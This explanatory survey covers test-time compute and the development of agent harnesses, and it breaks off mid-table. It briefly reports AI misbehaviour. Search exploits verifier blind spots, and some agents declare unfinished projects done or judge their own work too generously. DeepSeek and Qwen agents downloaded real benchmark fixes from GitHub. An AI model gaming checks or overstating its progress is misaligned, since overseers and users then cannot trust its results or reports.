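Coverage is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. On MATH, Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting the answer by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. These methods picked a wrong answer more than half the time, and over the same range the largest improvement any of them made was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

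Accuracy from voting levels off because extra votes only make it more certain that the model's most common answer wins. Suppose 10% of chains reach the right answer and 30% reach the most common wrong one. With 100 chains, at least one is almost certainly right, but the vote almost certainly goes to the wrong answer, and adding more chains wouldn't change that.

A verifier can do better, but it has to be very good when right answers are rare. Suppose that it accepts every right solution and also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted solution is right is

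p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If each attempt has a 50% chance of being right (p) and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions (f), 99% of accepted solutions are right. When p falls to 1%, only about half are, and at 0.1%, about 9%. More attempts add right solutions and accepted wrong ones in the same proportion, so a harder problem needs a stricter verifier.

This helps explain why extra sampling has been most useful in programming and formal mathematics. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Unit tests for code are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Of the 122 programming contest problems with solutions they could check, 35 had tests that rejected at least one supposedly correct solution.

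### Revising, searching or starting again

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 problems from the MATH benchmark and sorted them into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them.

For one method, the researchers fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers. Each training example contained up to four wrong solutions followed by a right one. The trained model kept improving well past four revisions, but it changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones at the next revision. They therefore chose among all the answers in the sequence instead of taking the last.

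Their other method used a verifier that scored partial solutions. To train it, they had the model finish solutions many times from a given step and estimated how often it reached the right answer. The verifier's scores could then guide a beam search. For example, the model writes 16 possible first steps, the search keeps the four with the highest scores, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

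Beam search did better than separate, complete attempts when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the budget grew. On easy problems, more searching lowered accuracy. The search was finding text that the verifier overrated, such as repetitive filler steps at the end or solutions of only one or two steps. DeepSeek had the same problem with reward models in training.

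Revisions worked best on easy problems, where the first answer was often nearly right. Harder problems did better with a mix of revisions and fresh starts, since the first approach might be hopeless. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues could match or nearly match ordinary best-of-N selection with a quarter of the computation, such as 64 attempts instead of 256. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per problem and left that computation out of the comparison.

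On many problems, extra thinking also let the small model beat one about 14 times larger for the same total computation. This depends on how much people use the model, because pretraining happens once but thinking takes computation on every query. On the hardest fifth of problems, none of the methods helped much, and using the computation to train a larger model worked better.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that, with well-chosen search methods, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

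Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to revise its answers because ordinary models were bad at it, and they expected later models to learn this in general training. R1-Zero soon did so, learning to check and revise within a single chain from rewards for right answers alone. A separate verifier still helps, but a good reasoning model does some of the checking itself as it writes.

### Questions that benefit little

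Most evidence for longer thinking comes from mathematics and programming. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues collected results from more than 100 papers and also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. In the published results, written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

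MMLU showed the same split. Up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

This study tested prompting, mostly on models without special training in reasoning. But R1's later advantage over DeepSeek-V3 was also larger on hard science questions, which often involve calculation, than on questions about obscure facts. A model that never learned a date can't work it out by thinking longer, though it may rule out some wrong guesses.

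Asking for steps also matters less once a model writes them by default. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), researchers at the Wharton School asked models the GPQA Diamond science questions 25 times each, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Among non-reasoning models, the instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average by 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 11.7, but it also made answers more variable, so models sometimes missed easy questions they would otherwise have got right. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3. With the instruction, reasoning models also took 20% to 80% longer to answer. They were already writing chains of thought without it, so these results are weak evidence of how much they need them.

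### Overthinking

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one kind of task, the model had to count an apple and an orange after reading an irrelevant probability about the apple's variety. Claude models tried to use the probability more often when given more room to reason. OpenAI's models were less easily distracted, but when a question was worded like a famous puzzle, they sometimes solved the puzzle instead. In another task, predicting students' grades, some models gave less weight to hours of study and more to weaker clues such as sleep as they reasoned for longer. Giving them worked examples largely corrected this.

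The researchers designed these questions to cause trouble, so the results show that overthinking exists but not how common it is. In 2025, Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues also found it on ordinary mathematics problems. They kept reasoning models going by adding words such as "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. Using the same number of tokens to generate separate chains and vote on the answer gave better results. But a model that has already reached a right answer may take a forced "Wait" as a sign that the answer is wrong, so a model that chooses when to stop may avoid much of this harm.

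Simply comparing long and short answers exaggerates how much length hurts accuracy, because harder attempts run longer. For one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wang and Reid found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy, which shrank to about zero among answers with the same plan.

In Takanami and Pehlevan's model of repeated correction, further steps can make results worse if pretraining covered too few tasks. Exactly at the threshold between too few tasks and enough, further steps still help, but halving the removable error takes four times as many steps.

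### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim of a hard limit came from Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

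Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as the first author. Apple had required a full list of moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which didn't fit in the 64,000 tokens the models could write, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves instead, the models wrote correct programs. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to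 solve some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Its point about the impossible puzzles was correct, but the output limit explains only part of the results. The models were already failing at Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around move 100. Asking for a program is also a different test, since many textbooks print that program.

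In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. When they used only river crossings that had solutions, the models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of people. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time.

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly even if the model's error rate per move is small and constant, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never recovers from an error completes eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. Catching errors along the way can make much larger puzzles solvable. Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a voting system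 that finished a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Apple's results show that early-2025 models were weak at carrying out long routines by hand. They don't support the broader idea that reasoning models fail beyond a modest level of complexity. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since done well on Corrêa's planning tasks, which were much harder than Apple's.

### Hours of thought and 4,000 open problems

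In July 2025, a month after Apple's paper, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants have two days to solve six problems, each requiring a proof several pages long, according to Scientific American. The new model thought for hours, whereas o1 had thought for seconds, according to an OpenAI statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted.

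A year later, models were solving problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find its solutions cost roughly $2,000. On October 6, 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

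*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by trying many candidates.

In one 199-page proof, the model showed that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a thin, tapering region. Another manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

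An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's normal computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Some problems took far more. OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both that result and the one on the zeta function came from outside the standard procedure.

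These results are hard to reconcile with a low limit on what long reasoning can achieve, but they don't show which kind of test-time compute produced them. Millions of tokens could be one very long chain of thought, many parallel attempts, or a mix of both. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

They also show how much depends on verification. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, so whoever chose what to publish had to separate those results from far more failures. By October 10, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean. Readers have to check the rest in the traditional way, and mistakes can spread. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error in one manuscript that led to the withdrawal of that manuscript and two others that relied on it.

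## How do agent harnesses work, and how did they develop?

OpenAI built one of the first harnesses for a large language model, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser so that it could look things up before answering a question. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a short summary of the session so far. It then had to output one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. Any other text counted as a step but had no effect.

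Every step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only record of what it had done. Browsing ended when the model output a command to stop, reached 100 actions or collected the maximum amount of quoted text. The model then wrote its answer from the quotes.

GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it had never seen the commands. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and fine-tuned the model to copy them. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. But the method was hard to extend because each new set of commands required thousands of demonstrations.

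### ReAct

A year later, in *ReAct* (short for reasoning and acting), Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got a model to use tools with at most six examples in its prompt. The model alternates between written thoughts and actions. If A is the set of available actions and L is the set of all possible texts, the model chooses each step from A ∪ L. A step from L is a thought, which changes nothing outside the model and returns no result, but the model can read it in later steps.

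Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia pages, and on Fever, which tests claim checking. The model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. For comparison, they also tested the model with thoughts, actions, or both removed from the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
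|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with a vote if it found no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, with ReAct if the chains disagreed too much | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did slightly worse than ordinary chain of thought. To see why, the researchers read 50 wrong answers from each method. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and the model often repeated the same thought and action. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures.

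Thoughts helped more on longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a task can take more than 50 steps. The model completed 71% of the games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. When the researchers limited the thoughts to restating what the model had observed and what remained to be done, the best result was 53%. The model did better when it could also use thoughts to divide up the goal and work out where an object was likely to be.

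*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that explanation. It attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld to examples that closely resembled the test problems, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. If so, a ReAct agent would have little guidance for an open-ended goal with no written example.

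### Why Auto-GPT went in circles

Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed a goal, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to split it into subtasks and carry them out using web searches and files. It soon became the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

At each step, GPT-4 wrote a plan, a criticism of its own work and the next command. Jina AI published one step from an agent that was supposed to build a to-do list website. The agent wrote "None" as its self-criticism and planned to check for updates to a web framework before starting on the site.

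GPT-4 then had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. According to Zilliz's *Revolutionizing Autonomous AI*, sending the whole history at every step would soon exceed the limit, but sending only recent messages, such as the last ten, cut the agent off from earlier information and could make it miss its goal. Once the record of a finished subtask had dropped out of the context, the agent could start that subtask again. At 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, 50 steps with a nearly full context window cost about $12, even if the agent was just repeating work.

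Auto-GPT also relied heavily on GPT-4's own assessment of its progress, so a mistake in one step could lead to more in the next. Still, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) reports that agents running GPT-4 in a similar loop beat models trained by imitation specifically for the tested tasks.

### Voyager's library of skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, a more successful harness for GPT-4, two months after Auto-GPT appeared. Its agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's current progress, then wrote a short program to carry it out. If the program worked, the harness saved it in a skill library with a description. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could build on.

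Programs rarely worked the first time, so the harness sent GPT-4 information about what had gone wrong. In one case, the game's feedback showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. Another program failed because there was no item called "acacia axe", and GPT-4 used the error message to rewrite the program to make a wooden axe. In a separate call, GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and suggested corrections. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

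The table shows the average number of rounds each system took to make its first tool of each kind, with a limit of 160. Each system had three runs. The researchers adapted Auto-GPT to the game and gave it the same game feedback and error messages.

| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
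| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Choosing tasks in a random order reduced the number of different items the agent found by 93%, because it attempted tasks it wasn't ready for. Removing the check on whether a task was complete reduced the number by 73%. The model mattered about as much, since the agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did in the same harness.

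Voyager's library also helped another agent, Auto-GPT. On four new tasks in a fresh world, Auto-GPT failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it.

### An interface designed for models

Minecraft is a game, so it was unclear whether the same approach would help with ordinary work. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a harder test based on 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. A system receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its change in one attempt, without being able to explore the code or run anything.

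*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let the model explore the project, edit files and run programs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the problems this way, compared with 1.31% when it worked from retrieved files. The best retrieval result with any model was 3.8%.

SWE-agent's main idea was that a model needs an interface suited to its own weaknesses, just as programmers benefit from a good code editor. It showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers. One command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. A syntax checker rejected edits that would break the code and returned the error. If a command produced no output, the harness returned a message saying it had run successfully.

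Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and tested each version on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 of the problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No example session in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of shortened older results | 15.0% |
| Whole files instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
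| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |

A difference of three percentage points is only nine problems, so the smaller differences may be partly chance. The larger ones show that a badly designed tool can be worse than none. When search results appeared one at a time, the model tended to go through every one and use up its budget or context window. Showing the model whole files also lowered its score, even though they contained more information.

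Editing was still difficult, and at least one edit failed in just over half the runs. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that raising their limit of $4 per problem would help much.

### The case for a fixed pipeline

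Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, thought that models weren't ready to choose their own steps. They pointed out that models misused complicated tools, got lost among the possible actions, and let one misleading result affect everything that followed. Their system took every problem through the same stages:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, and a search program adds others.
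2. It narrows these down to classes and functions, then to places to edit.
3. It writes several possible repairs, along with tests that try to reproduce the problem.
4. The software runs those tests and the project's existing ones, then selects a repair.

Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. OpenAI used it to report the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. Agentless still used feedback from tests, but the model couldn't choose the next step, so if the first stage missed the right file, the model couldn't go back and look for it.

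Xia and colleagues also found flaws in the benchmark. For example, 10% of the Lite problems lacked information needed to solve them, and 4.3% contained the exact solution. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified to fix such faults, including vague descriptions and overly specific tests (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). It became the standard measure of coding agents. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that it was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

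### The parts of a modern harness

Claude Code and Codex, both released in 2025, gave control back to the model. Most of their parts address failures seen in earlier agents.

| Part | What it does | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Describe each tool and its inputs in a fixed format | Commands that the harness can't run |
| Clear error messages | Report what failed and why | Repeating the same mistake |
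| Planning list | Keeps the remaining subtasks in the context | Skipping a subtask or drifting from the goal |
| Compaction | Replaces old messages with a summary | Running out of context window |
| Memory files | Store notes on disk | Starting a new session with no record of the last one |
| Subagents | Do part of the work in a separate context | Filling the main transcript with details |
| Stopping rules | End the run or send the agent back to work | Endless loops and premature endings |

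In the definition Bolin shows, Codex's shell tool takes three inputs: the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Calling the planning tool adds an updated plan to the transcript, much like a ReAct thought, and doesn't change the user's project. Users at first had to run a command to compact the transcript, but Codex now does this automatically when the transcript passes a set length.

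Compaction isn't always enough for work that lasts days. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such an agent to a team of engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Some agents tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway through. Others saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the whole project finished. To fix this, Anthropic had the first session create a setup script, a progress log and an initial saved version of the code for later sessions to use. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a working system of this kind in an evening. Commercial products mainly add security, monitoring and crash recovery.

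A subagent is another call to a model, with its own instructions and transcript. It can, for example, read 30 files and return one paragraph, so the main agent doesn't need all 30 in its context. A separate agent can also check the work, as in Voyager, which helps because agents tend to judge their own work too generously. Anthropic addressed this problem in 2026 with a harness of several agents.

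### One bug fix, step by step

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical repair in which the agent reads files, runs tests, edits the code, fixes a formatting error and tests again. The table follows that sequence for an invented bug that stops users from logging in if they type their email address with a capital letter.

| Step | The model's output | What the harness contributes |
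|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan to reproduce the bug, fix it and test it | Puts the request, tool definitions and project instructions in the prompt, and keeps the plan there |
| 2 | A search for the login code | Runs the search and returns two matching files |
| 3 | A new test that logs in as "Ana@example.com" | Runs it and returns the failure "no user found" |
| 4 | An edit that converts the typed address to lowercase | Checks that the agent may change this file, then saves the edit |
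| 5 | A command to run all the tests | Returns one failure, because an old account was stored with a capital letter |
| 6 | An edit that also ignores capitals in stored addresses | Saves the edit and returns a warning about an unused line |
| 7 | An edit that removes the line, and a command to run the tests again | Returns a full pass |
| 8 | A message describing the repair | Finds no tool call in the output and ends the loop |

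The first edit looked reasonable, and only the existing test for old accounts showed that it was wrong.

### What a test adds to reasoning

In this example, the model couldn't have learned about the old account just by thinking longer. This can be put in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be everything the model has to work with, including what it learned in training, and let Y be a fact that X leaves uncertain. The model produces its chain of thought C from X and some random sampling, while a test result R also depends on Y. Then

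I(Y; C | X) = 0

I(Y; R | X) can be greater than 0

Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of eight places. A test that rules out half of the remaining places provides one bit of information, so three such tests are enough to find the bug. Reasoning helps the model choose those tests and interpret the results. But if X leaves all eight places equally likely, no chain of thought can narrow them down.

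Tests also help when the model has already read all the relevant code. The model could in principle work out the result by tracing the program, but tracing is slow and easy to get wrong, as Nye and colleagues' early experiments showed. Running the program is quick and far more reliable.

This is one reason coding agents became useful early. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, report many mistakes automatically, and many projects already have tests. Auto-GPT's users often gave it goals with no comparable check, such as researching a market.

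### Why the same loop began to work

Auto-GPT and Codex both call a model, carry out its command and call it again, but their models are very different. The context window grew from about 8,000 tokens in Auto-GPT's GPT-4 to 128,000 in the GPT-4 Turbo that SWE-agent used. One file in an example from Yang and colleagues has 3,093 lines, far too many for the smaller window. They also found Llama 3's 8,000-token window too small for SWE-agent. But a large window alone isn't enough, since GPT-4 Turbo did worse when it kept its full history.

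Models also became better at following instructions for unfamiliar tools. WebGPT needed about 6,000 demonstrations, and ReAct needed up to six examples. By 2024, removing SWE-agent's single example lowered its score by less than two percentage points. Codex gives the model written descriptions of its tools.

Part of that improvement came from training on trajectories, which are records of an agent's thoughts, actions and results. In 2022, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 trajectories that had led to correct answers, much as STaR trained on successful chains of thought. ReAct had been the worst of four methods when these models were only prompted, but it was the best after fine-tuning. The smaller model fine-tuned this way outperformed the larger one with any of the four prompting methods. Fine-tuning on answers or chains of thought alone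 worked much less well. Yao and colleagues suggested that this taught the models to memorize facts, while training on trajectories taught them how to look facts up.

Developers have since moved from copying trajectories to reinforcement learning in the kind of interactive environments that Guo and colleagues describe. A coding model trained this way encounters its own failed edits, and the training reinforces the attempts that recover from them. Recovering from failed edits was a major weakness of the models in SWE-agent. Habryka expected this kind of training to matter a lot, but companies rarely publish enough to separate its effect from the effects of longer context windows and better pretraining.

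### Why harnesses became simpler

SWE-agent's special commands helped a lot in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with them and 11% with an ordinary shell. A later program from the same project, mini-swe-agent, has only the shell. A custom editor became less useful once models could edit files reliably with standard commands. Agentless had a similar problem, because the fixed stages that kept a model from choosing bad steps also restricted models that could choose well.

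Parts of a harness can become outdated within months. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the end of its context window, so Anthropic made the harness restart it with a fresh context. Anthropic later tried the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and now cites the restarts as an example of an assumption that can go stale.

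However capable a model is, it needs a harness to run its commands, limit what it can access and store notes that outlast the context window. Some harnesses have therefore gained features even as their editing and search tools became simpler. AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026) describes a version of Codex with tools that keep running between steps, approval for commands outside a restricted area, and loops that keep the agent working toward a goal.

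## How much of an agent's success comes from its harness?

Every agent needs a harness, so developers usually want to know how much better one working harness is than another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using only published results. They estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement as each technique they considered. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. But the techniques included prompting, answer selection and fine-tuning as well as harnesses.

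Controlled comparisons appeared in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reported that changing the harness could make it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy, and that harnesses explained more of the variation in their data than models did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a 28-point gap between two harnesses running the same model. But in February METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own general-purpose harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) and *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found average differences close to zero.

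| Study | What it compared | Size | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly benchmark-specific harnesses with one general-purpose harness | 18 models, 8 benchmarks | Usually higher with the specific harness, but lower for some models |
| Starace | ReAct with two harnesses that plan explicitly | 5 models, 139 questions, 3 attempts each | Up to 28 points for one model |
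| METR | Claude Code with ReAct, and Codex with Triframe | 1 model for each pair | Not statistically significant |
| Liu and Han | Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent | 7 models on 45 hard tasks, 4 of them on up to 445 others | Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent 0.2 points apart on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2) |
| Arjmandi | Each company's own harness with a neutral one | 2 models, 80 tasks each | −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

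### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of models in more than one harness. Their baseline was a general-purpose harness in which the model does everything by writing Python, including searching the web. They acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on this baseline, and that one without tools would have made the other harnesses look far better. A harness designed for one benchmark may do worse on other work.

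The 100-fold saving is an extreme case. It compares the cheapest way to reach the same accuracy in each harness, and the two may use different models. To compare the effects of harnesses and models, the researchers predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price, then added the identity of either the harness or the model. Adding the harness improved the prediction more, but this result depends on which harnesses and models are in the data. One very bad harness would make harnesses explain more of the variation, as a few weak models would for models. In Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, models mattered more. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

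Starace's questions came from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and combining facts. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a harness that gave planning, acting and rating to separate roles. But ReAct had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so Starace acknowledges that the gap mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The 28-point gap also excludes runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's API, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The models' built-in reasoning was also turned off, which may have made explicit planning more useful than it would be in normal use.

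One of Starace's results isolates the effect of the loop's structure. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse on the easier questions, scoring only 22.6%, when it had to write a complete plan before acting.

The code that connects a harness to a benchmark sometimes matters more than the harness. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness solved 19.1% of tasks with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with a full version.

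METR's baselines were much stronger because it uses them for its regular time-horizon measurements. One of them, Triframe, is more elaborate than Codex. It uses separate model calls to give advice, propose several actions and rate them, then executes the highest-rated one. METR recalculated its results on many random resamples of the tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

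A shortage of tokens doesn't explain this, because the time horizon barely changed when METR gave Claude Code four times as many. But Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, and in METR's tests the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also thought that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better.

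### Reruns as a yardstick

An agent can fail a task that it solved the day before, even if nothing has changed. Liu and Han therefore reran the same model in the same harness and used the variation between runs as a baseline. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They cut off the agents' internet access because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their early attempts.

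On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes between success and failure. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. When only one harness solved a task, that was mostly luck as well. Among tasks where two harnesses disagreed in both of two runs, the same harness solved the task both times in 5 cases, and a different harness solved it each time in 7.

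Variation on this scale makes small studies unreliable. If two runs disagree on a fraction d of n tasks, and neither setup is really better, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about

√(d / n)

With d = 13% and n = 45, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han could detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five.

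Even a large study can mislead if it includes only one run. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have suggested a harness effect if it had been the only run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

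### Averages that hide opposite effects

Arjmandi compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software with deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. The tasks came from private code and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Claude Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from private code (95% interval −17.2 to −0.8), but 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems (+2.6 to +44.7). The two effects almost cancel:

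(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems is a very small sample, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 did not show the pattern; it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

How Arjmandi graded slow runs also affected the comparison. He stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed by then. With Opus, deepagents reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs, and in 11 of those the code was already correct. If reaching the limit had counted as failure, as an early design document specified, deepagents would have had 69 successes instead of 80, compared with 78 for Anthropic's harness.

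Liu and Han also found large effects for particular pairs of models and harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

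In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of models, harnesses and benchmarks and found even bigger effects. The table shows part of their results on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, as the percentage solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
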